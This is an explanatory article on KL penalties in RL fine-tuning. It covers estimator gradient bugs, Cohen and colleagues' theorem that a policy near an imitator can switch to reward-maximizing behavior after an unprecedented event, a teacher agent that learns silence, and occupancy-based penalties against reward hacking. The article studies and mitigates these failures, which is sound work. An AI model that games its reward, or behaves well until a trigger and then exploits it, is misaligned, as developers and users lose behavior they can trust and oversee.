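At p = 0.5, each sampled "comply" pushes p down and each sampled "refuse" pushes it up, both with strength 2β. Averaged over n samples, these pushes cancel except for random noise of about 2β/√n. If a developer sees the model drifting and raises β tenfold, the noise grows tenfold but the penalty still does not restrain the drift. The same is true for a larger vocabulary, because probabilities sum to 1 and so their changes sum to zero.

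K1 works as a penalty when it is placed in the reward. At p = 0.5, its slope is then 1.609 − (−0.588) = 2.197, which is exactly the slope of KL(π ‖ π₀).

### K3 in the loss

The same calculation for K3 in the loss gives an average slope of

0.9/(1−p) − 0.1/p,

or 1.6 at p = 0.5. This is the slope of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The table compares the options at p = 0.5, where the correct slope is 2.197.

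| Estimator | Slope when in the reward | Slope when in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 2.197 | 0 |
| K2 | 1.122 | 2.197 |
| K3 | 0.597 | 1.600 |

K2 is the worst of the three at estimating KL divergence, but it has the right gradient when used in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025) prove these results for the loss in general in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They call the restraint from K3 incidental because it comes entirely from the term r − 1, which averages zero and is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ keeps the estimate of KL(π ‖ π₀) right on average, but makes the gradient λ times that of KL(π₀ ‖ π). With λ = −1, the penalty would push the policy away from the reference model.

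For whole responses, the gradient of K3 in the loss doesn't exactly match even the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π). KL(π₀ ‖ π) is an average over text from the reference model, but the code uses text the policy wrote. The code also computes the loss token by token, which ignores the effect of early tokens on later ones. If opening with "Sure" leads to text on which the models differ greatly, the loss penalizes the differences in that text but doesn't penalize the opening for leading to them.

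### Why the direction matters

Suppose training moves 10% of the probability to a response that the reference model never gives, and shrinks everything else in proportion. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is then ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, while KL(π ‖ π₀) is infinite. Real language models give almost every response some probability, so KL(π ‖ π₀) is finite in practice. It is 1.06 nats for a one-in-a-million response and higher for a rarer one. KL(π₀ ‖ π) stays at about 0.105 nats however rare the response is, because it averages over the reference model's responses, which almost never include this one.

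The opposite holds for lost behavior. If the policy drops a response that the reference model gives 10% of the time, KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.105 nats and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite. A penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π) therefore protects old behaviors from disappearing but does little to stop new ones. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "reverse", so the formula is a safer guide than the name.)

The difference can be very large when there is a reward to gain. If the earlier one-in-a-million exploit earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a penalty on KL(π ‖ π₀) uses the exploit in 2.2% of responses. Tang and Munos also give the formula for the best policy under a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π), and with the same β that policy uses the exploit in 90% of responses. The rate would still be 90% if the exploit had started at one in a billion, provided training found it.

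*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) shows the same weakness in single updates. With K1 in the reward, the pull on an overproduced response is proportional to ln(π/π₀), which keeps growing, while with K3 in the loss it is proportional to 1 − π₀/π, which never exceeds 1. For a response that has risen from one in a million to 10%, the pull is 11.5 with K1 and 1 with K3. For a response that has become 1,000 times rarer than under the reference model, the pulls are 6.9 and 999 in the other direction. Training seldom samples such a response, but the update is very large when it does. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company that developed GRPO, attributes noisy and unstable training to these updates.

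### What happened in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The current policy generated each batch of responses.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
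|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Zero | Unstable for some β with Qwen, and for all but 0.1 with Llama |
| K3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | KL(π₀ ‖ π), token by token | Stable |

The two-token example suggests why K3 fails when used in the reward. Suppose the policy complies 1% of the time and the reference model 10%. K3 is then 6.70 for complying and 0.004 for refusing, so the penalty makes complying rarer and moves the policy further from the reference model.

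K1 in the reward produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss, the other stable configuration. Shah and colleagues tested both on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6.2% in mathematics and 19.1% in the sciences. Llama improved more in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%), so the results don't establish that a correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar subjects.

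It is also unclear whether better control of KL divergence caused the gains. Shah and colleagues measured KL(π₀ ‖ π) for Qwen during training. It was lower with K3 in the loss, as the theory predicts, but they say this does not explain the difference in accuracy. Higher values of β generally lowered accuracy, and in another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the model trained with no penalty did best.

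The penalty was more useful when the responses came from a copy of the model several updates old, a practice that speeds up large training runs. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B became unstable when trained on an arithmetic puzzle, but it trained stably with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. None of the four configurations has an exactly correct gradient in that setting, so even a biased penalty can stabilize training.

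### The case for leaving it alone

Many developers use K3 in the loss and get good models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, finds this practice in nearly every GRPO implementation.

K3 in the loss often works because the two directions of KL divergence nearly agree when the two models are close. If the probability of complying rises from 10% to 11%, KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.00054 nats and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 0.00052. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found that K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. Liu and colleagues, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 0.5, found that K3 in the loss did restrain the model, though less than K2 did, so *What Broke & Why* goes too far in concluding that it barely does.

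The agreement breaks down when the policy is far from the reference model, which is when the developer most needs the penalty. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL divergence, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while putting K3 in the loss made little progress.

A developer could also choose to limit KL(π₀ ‖ π) to preserve the reference model's range of responses. That is reasonable if the developer knows the code limits this divergence and sets β accordingly. Tang and Munos consider the usual implementation a bug because its users meant to limit KL(π ‖ π₀).

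Good accuracy doesn't show that a penalty is working. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training curves for K1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. A missing penalty may even look like an improvement on mathematics problems, where *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can give better results. The harm is more likely to appear when the policy can exploit the reward, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with a language model as judge.

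### Repairs

The simplest fixes are to put K1 in the reward or K2 in the loss. Both give the correct gradient for a single choice. For whole responses, each token's penalty must also include the K1 values of the tokens after it.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the token's probability under the policy that produced it. When the two policies are identical, the ratio is 1 and the measured value doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient is not zero, so differentiating the product restores the missing first sum. In the two-token example, this adds 0.597 to 1.600, giving the correct 2.197. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a short general proof for single tokens. The ratio also corrects for responses from an older policy, which GRPO's usual KL term does not, though very large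 ratios make the estimate noisy.

These changes need little extra computation, but developers have to know to make them. XTuner, an open-source training library, offers K1 as a setting for its KL loss. Training with K1 in the loss runs without an error and reports a plausible KL divergence, so the problem is easy to miss. Another library, verl, documented an option that combined K3's value with K2's gradient, but the option crashed on first use until MaxwellJryao (2026) fixed it and added a test comparing the two gradients.

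### Measuring KL separately

A developer can test the penalty by training several copies of the model that differ only in β, including one with β = 0, and measuring each one's KL divergence outside the training code. To do this, the developer samples new responses from each trained model, computes ln π(y) − ln π₀(y) for each whole response, and averages the results. If the penalty works, KL(π ‖ π₀) falls as β rises. With K1 in the loss, it doesn't fall, apart from random variation. Also measuring KL(π₀ ‖ π), on responses sampled from the reference model, helps show which direction the penalty restrains.

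The samples must come from the model under test. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on any other text, K3 does not estimate KL divergence in either direction. The KL value in the training log can therefore mislead after the first update on a batch, because the responses then come from an older policy. With K1 in the loss, training can then lower the estimate just by making those responses less likely, regardless of their probability under the reference model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports an experiment with K1 in the loss in which the policy drifted without restraint and the estimated KL divergence fell far below zero, although the true value cannot be negative.

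*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that even with the right samples, K1 is noisy and can be negative by chance. Taking more samples reduces the noise, as does calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token instead of only the sampled token. Tang and Munos compared reward with separately measured KL divergence across values of β. A higher β let the model reach the same reward at a lower KL divergence when the penalty worked, but with K1 in the loss, the model had the highest KL divergence for a given reward, whatever the value of β.

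## A KL budget measured against an imitation of people

Even a correctly implemented KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference model, which is usually a network trained to imitate human text. Developers trust this model because they trust people, at least to avoid certain disasters. The penalty therefore limits the policy's distance from the imitation, when developers want to limit its distance from the people being imitated.

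The KL penalty is supposed to enforce the rule in the title of *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. In that paper, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a capable optimizer can exploit the gap between people and an imitation of them, even when the imitator has learned from a lot of data.

### Close to the imitator but far from the people

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that this inequality can fail for KL divergence.

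Let τ be the trusted people, β the imitator and π the new policy. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and the new policy is identical to the imitator. Then

KL(π ‖ β) = 0,
KL(τ ‖ β) = ln(1/0.995) = 0.005 nats,
KL(π ‖ τ) = ∞.

The last value is infinite because the policy sometimes does something the people never do. Replacing 0.5% with a smaller number can bring the people arbitrarily close to the imitator, but the last value stays infinite.

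The gap also matters when the people's probability is tiny but not zero. If they take the action once in a billion times, a policy that always takes it is ln(200) = 5.3 nats from the imitator and 20.7 nats from the people. A budget of 10 nats measured from the imitator therefore allows a policy that the same budget measured from the people would forbid.

Better pretraining does not reliably close the gap. Pretraining lowers KL(τ ‖ β), which is an average over text that people wrote, so it depends very little on the probability β assigns to actions people never take.

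### What an imitator cannot rule out

The paper's main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which starts with many candidate models of human behavior and gives more weight to those that predict it well. Cohen and colleagues use an idealized version called Solomonoff induction. Its candidates are all computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight.

For any program that predicts people well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and from then on chooses whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so their relative weight depends only on the second program's extra length, Δ bits. Those bits describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, and include some fixed code for planning.

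When the event happens, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least 2^−Δ to reward-maximizing behavior, even if the people it imitates would never act that way. An optimizer can raise this probability to 1 while adding at most Δ × ln 2 nats of KL divergence. If Δ were 30 bits, the probability would be about one in a billion and the added divergence at most 20.8 nats. The policy can copy the imitator until the event occurs, which uses none of its KL budget. Once it has switched to maximizing reward, the divergence barely increases further, however long the policy runs.

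Without any optimization, the imitator would show the behavior in only about one in a billion samples. This fits *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would by itself threaten human extinction.

More training data barely increases the KL divergence that the switch requires. It does so only because more of the simple events have already occurred in the data, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the date as the event, since some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. Even with a thousand times more data, a developer may therefore be unable to raise the budget safely.

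That proof has limited practical relevance because no real system will ever reach step 10¹⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a more practical example, since the cars keep encountering road conditions that are absent from enormous datasets.

The size of Δ is also unknown. If the extra code took 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, the bound would be 1,109 nats, and the theorem would not cover a budget of 20 nats. But a cap of 0.01 nats per token would permit 1,109 nats after about 111,000 tokens.

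The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget. This is concerning if high reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

Capping total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize reward, even if the reference model copies people perfectly. These can include actions that people never take, whose probability would stay at zero under any finite KL budget measured from a perfect copy.

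### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and a trained agent wrote the teacher's. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

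They first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed weight, but high rewards overwhelmed it, and a weight large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy network that takes a total KL budget for the episode and stays within it. During training, they gradually raised the budget from zero to 10 or 20 nats.

Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others, so the results cover three successful agents at each budget.

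The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Silent exchanges earn more in total because they are short, so more of them fit in an episode. If a normal exchange took 40 tokens and a silent one took 8, an episode could fit six normal exchanges, earning at most 6, or 32 silent ones, earning 16.

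With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent could establish this pattern and also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost its whole budget to make empty replies more likely.

At both budgets, the agent used a large part of the total in its first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing uses little of the budget. But the network's design may have encouraged the agent to use its budget early. One of the network's outputs sets the share of the remaining budget to use on the next token. This share started at 1/16, so before the agent had learned anything, it would use half the budget in 11 tokens.

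GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model in 2024, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the policy with the larger budget, counting the untrained Mixtral model as having a budget of zero.

| Question | 20 nats against Mixtral | 10 nats against Mixtral | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% (±3.6) | 15.3% (±4.1) | 17.7% (±4.3) |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% (±2.2) | 29.0% (±5.1) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

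The margins are 95% confidence intervals, each with the width expected from about 300 comparisons. They cover uncertainty about the judge's preferences but not variation between training runs. Still, most readers would prefer a teacher who answers, even without a stronger judge to confirm it.

It is harder to establish whether the imitator was at fault, because the deliberately crude reward gave the agent an incentive to stay silent, and a budget of 10 nats is loose even when measured from real people. Cohen and colleagues argue that it was. A 10-nat budget can make a behavior certain only if it already occurs at least about once in 22,000 attempts. They find it implausible that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy trained with the 10-nat budget was more than 10 nats from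 real people.

This is a judgment about human conversations, not a measurement, and it assumes the policy becomes repeatedly silent in nearly every episode. If it did so in only half, the same 10 nats would be compatible with a starting frequency of about one in 2 billion. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one step of the theory. According to the theory, high-reward behavior should be simple because planning for reward takes little code, but silence is simple for other reasons.

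### Budgets per token and per episode

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average budget per token. The teacher's share of empty replies nevertheless stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

A KL budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token. The first was enough to produce near-constant silence, but the second only partly produced it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total KL divergence.

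The advice matters most for agents that work on long tasks. If a permanent switch in behavior uses 10 nats of the KL budget, a per-token cap of 0.01 nats would rule it out in a 100-token answer, where the total budget is 1 nat. The same cap would permit the switch in a 100,000-token task, where the total budget is 1,000 nats.

A fixed total also restricts useful changes, because they add up too. An agent that writes better code than the reference model may differ from it a little at thousands of tokens, and a total of 10 nats would allow almost no difference at each one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result in a simplified setting with exact gradients. A penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the best possible reward also permits large deviations, including ones that make the best responses much rarer.

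In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggests applying the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the whole conversation must look normal. A summary reading "the teacher never spoke" might stand out where a single blank line would not. The commenter notes that someone would have to test whether unwanted policies have less probable summaries than wanted ones.

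### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a more cautious imitator, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests an action from the demonstrator.

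Suppose an assistant is learning to choose restaurants as a travel agent would. One plausible model of the travel agent picks Italian 70% of the time and Thai 30%. Another picks Italian 50%, Thai 20% and a steakhouse 30%. The imitator picks Italian 50% of the time and Thai 20%, never picks the steakhouse, and asks for help the other 30%.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Every ratio π/β is then at least as large as the corresponding ratio π/τ, so

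KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ people).

Capping the left side therefore also caps the right side, which fixes the mismatch. An action that people never take gets zero probability, so no finite KL budget allows it. However, 10 nats is still not a small distance.

The parameter α sets how unlikely a model can be and still count as plausible. The correct model of the demonstrator stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. For 99% confidence, α must be at most w/100.

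Caution on this scale could mean a great deal of asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results forever, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The total is finite, so requests become rarer over time. But with two actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, the bound is about 5 × 10³¹. The imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone could run it and still stay within that bound.

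The results of a toy experiment were much better than the bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated the travel agent with about half a million candidate models, three fussy clients and 32,768 time steps. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help in roughly 4% of those steps.

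That experiment satisfied the proof's main assumption, since the true demonstrator was one of the candidates. No candidate will match a real person exactly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not prove that a close match is enough. Nobody knows how to compute a faithful version of the repair for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it on their silent teacher. They suggest that a group of differently trained models might approximate the plausible set, but hesitate to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic.

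The repair may also keep an AI from doing what developers want most. One LessWrong commenter objects that the plan works "right up until you want" an AI to do something people can't. Another argues that in unfamiliar situations, people can often still recognize a good result when they can no longer recognize normal behavior, so they could reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and expect their approach to achieve decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

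### Follow-up work

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) keep the idea of asking for help but drop the KL budget. Their agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Experience makes familiar situations look safe to the agent, but it believes that an event that has never happened before might bring a reward of −L from then on. When the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1.

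This targets the simple, unprecedented events that the 2024 theorem relies on. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to trigger a given event that a short program can recognize. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required, and the theorem's upper limit on the number of safety handovers rises in proportion to L. The agent is not computable and nobody has tested it. It also avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor without the safeguard.

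The forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests reducing such drawbacks by making an agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is lying. It adds that an agent too cautious to act would at least fail gracefully.

Some need for help seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can do better if it can apply what it learns to similar situations and the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that under standard assumptions of this kind, an agent can become self-sufficient and earn high reward even when some mistakes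 are permanent.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes the most closely related method tested on large language models. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The new method splits the pairs into separate sets, trains a version of the model on each, and favors responses that every version gives a reasonable probability. It beat the standard method on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

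Their method rescales the minimum probabilities to sum to 1, so it always tries to answer and never asks for help. Rescaling also raises probabilities above the minimum, which removes the guarantee that no action is more likely than it would be under the demonstrator. The versions start from the same pretrained model, so they may share its mistakes. Exact sampling slows down when the versions disagree, which is when caution matters most.

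Training practice has moved away from the setup that the 2024 paper criticized. The conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes all leading language models as regularized to a purely predictive model. Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty, and others keep it very small. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. In its own experiments on a mathematics model, measuring KL from the original pretrained model led to rapid deterioration, so it used the best checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning as the reference instead. A small KL divergence from that checkpoint is even weaker evidence that a model behaves like people, because reinforcement learning has already moved the checkpoint away from the model that imitated them.

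## Similar actions that lead to different outcomes

A KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but when a policy acts in an environment, the harm depends on what its actions lead to. In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2023) object that the usual penalty does not account for how much more some actions matter than others.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car on a cliff road. A safe policy drives slowly and stays on the road. A developer trains a new policy to arrive sooner, but the reward leaves out staying on the road. The developer also penalizes the new policy when its action probabilities differ from the safe policy's.

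Suppose the safe policy has a one-in-a-million chance of swerving off a cliff each second, and the new policy has a one-in-1,000 chance. The new policy's KL divergence from the safe policy is only 0.006 nats per second, but it has a 63% chance of swerving off the cliff during a 1,000-second drive. Driving at 31 miles per hour instead of 30 could produce a much larger divergence but hardly change the risk. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the increase in swerving may therefore also prevent most useful changes.

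### Measuring where a policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the situations that the two policies reach. A state describes the environment at one moment, such as the car's position and speed. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, gives the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a step 100 steps in the future counts 37% as much as the present one. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

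A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a), where R is the reward for taking action a in state s. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average reward, whatever R is. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the averages can differ by at most the total variation between the occupancy measures. (Laidlaw and colleagues state the bound as the sum of all the absolute differences, which is twice as large as it needs to be.)

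This is the second of two propositions in their March 2024 version. The first is that no similar guarantee exists for actions. However small a divergence the developer allows, there is an environment where a policy within that limit loses almost all the reward that the safe policy earns, and where the best policy can be arbitrarily far from the safe one.

### A robot that never leaves

The proof uses an environment with two states. In this version, a delivery robot starts in a depot, where it earns 0 for each step it waits. Leaving earns 1 and takes it to the street, where it stays permanently. On the street, it earns 0.99 per step on its usual route and 1 on a better one. The safe policy leaves the depot with probability 0.1 at each step and takes the better route once in 22,000 steps.

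With γ = 0.99, the safe policy's average reward is 0.908. The table compares the safe policy with one that always waits and with the best policy, which leaves at once and always takes the better route.

| | Always waits | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 1 |
| Action KL from the safe policy, per step (nats) | 0.105 | 9.92 |
| Total variation in states and actions | 0.917 | 0.991 |
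| Total variation in states only | 0.908 | 0.082 |

A cap of 1 nat per step forbids the best policy but allows the useless one, in which the robot waits forever. At each step, the useless policy differs from the safe policy by only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, even though a robot following the safe policy soon leaves.

Averaging over steps causes part of this problem. At γ = 0.99, the discount weights sum to 100, so the waiting robot's total action KL is 10.5 nats. The KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures cannot exceed their total action KL, so capping the total limits the change in outcomes. But the best policy's total is 992 nats, nearly all of it from choosing a slightly better route, so a cap tight enough to stop the waiting would also rule out the best policy.

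Comparing occupancy doesn't automatically fix this either. In the third row of the table, the best policy is farther from the safe one than the waiting policy is, because the robot takes an unusual action at almost every step. Only comparing states without actions puts the two in a sensible order. That comparison bounds the lost reward only when reward depends on the state and not the action, which is nearly true here. The bound also grows with the range of rewards. If an ordinary step earns 1 and a disaster loses a million, a total variation of 0.001 still allows an average loss of about 1,000.

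The first proposition concerns environments built to make the action limit fail, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a failure in a standard test environment, in which a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid. The true reward depends on how many plants are watered. The training reward also increases when the robot stands in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Compared with the desired policy, the policy of standing in the sprinkler is closer to the safe policy in its actions but farther from it in occupancy.

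### A definition based on correlation

Later versions of the paper, retitled *Correlated Proxies* (2024), include a formal definition of reward hacking (exploiting a faulty reward). In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw gives the informal standard as "you kind of know it when you see it", with the example of a boat in a racing game that collects points instead of finishing laps.

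In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this too strict, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward would qualify. They instead require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy replaces the safe policy and only has to be a reasonable starting point. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

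Their traffic simulation, in which a few autonomous cars merge onto a highway among human drivers, fits this definition. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximize average speed stops an autonomous car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind that car wait forever.

The definition makes the base policy the standard of acceptable behavior. If the base policy already harms people, a new policy that does the same amount of harm does not count as reward hacking.

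### Why KL on occupancy is not enough

Replacing actions with states leaves the weakness of KL divergence with rare events. If a new policy for giving insulin raises the share of steps with dangerously low blood sugar from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence between the occupancy measures can still be as low as 0.082 nats. *Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends the chi-squared divergence,

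χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ μ(s, a) × ( μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 ),

where μ₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so in the insulin example it is at least 100. If a developer capped it at 1, a one-in-a-million state could take up at most about 0.1% of the new policy's time.

The main theorem turns this into a guarantee about the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation under that policy. Then

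gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ).

With a correlation of r = 0.8 between the proxy and true rewards, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The correlation has to hold only for behavior the base policy produces, so a developer could estimate it by having people rate a sample of that behavior.

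Limiting chi-squared divergence also prevents many of the failures that the heavy-tail theorem describes for KL penalties. In the earlier example of a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million as t grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while the KL divergence shrinks. But the guarantee needs finite standard deviations, and if the tail were heavy enough to violate this, a policy could again gain unlimited reward with a tiny divergence.

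Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on differences in actions, including chi-squared, there is an environment where a policy can improve its penalized score while its true reward falls below the base policy's. In their construction, the new policy doubles the chance of moving from a good state to a bad one that it can never leave. With γ = 0.99, that chance rises from 1% to 2% per step. If the policy starts in the good state, its share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%, while the divergence is 0.004 nats for each step spent in the good state.

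### Training with a discriminator

A policy outputs its action probabilities directly, but nobody can calculate its occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the new policy's occupancy measure to the base policy's with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell which policy a state and action came from. If a state-action pair appears nine times as often in the new policy's runs as in the base policy's, the discriminator's ideal output is ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

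Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeatedly runs both policies, trains the discriminator on the results, lowers the reward for situations that the new policy visits too often, and updates the new policy on the altered rewards. In the insulin environment, where they could make the comparison, the discriminator's output closely matched the exact log ratio.

The insulin environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can stay close to the base policy and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Another environment simulates lockdown decisions during a pandemic, and its proxy reward leaves out some political drawbacks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores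 are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

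Every penalty prevented the worst of the reward hacking. For insulin, the action penalty only kept the policy near its starting point, while both occupancy penalties recovered most of the possible improvement, so nearly all the gain came from switching from actions to occupancy. For the tomatoes, chi-squared mattered more, but only with occupancy, since chi-squared on actions scored just 6.24. The traffic results are much closer together, and for the pandemic every method fell far short of training on the true reward.

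These figures are for occupancy over states and actions together. Comparing occupancy over states alone did better in the pandemic environment (−10.68 with chi-squared) and worse in the traffic environment (−2.18, barely above the base policy), so a developer has to know which version suits the environment.

The table also uses the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. A developer who could check the true reward would have less need for a proxy. For insulin, only three of the seven chi-squared penalty strengths they tried beat the base policy. The weakest gave −164.0 and the strongest −113.3.

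The result at the strongest setting is surprising because the theorem implies that, for any positive correlation, a policy that exactly maximized the penalized score at this setting could not do worse than the base policy. The likely causes are errors in the discriminator's estimate or incomplete training, either of which can produce a policy that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### The language-model test

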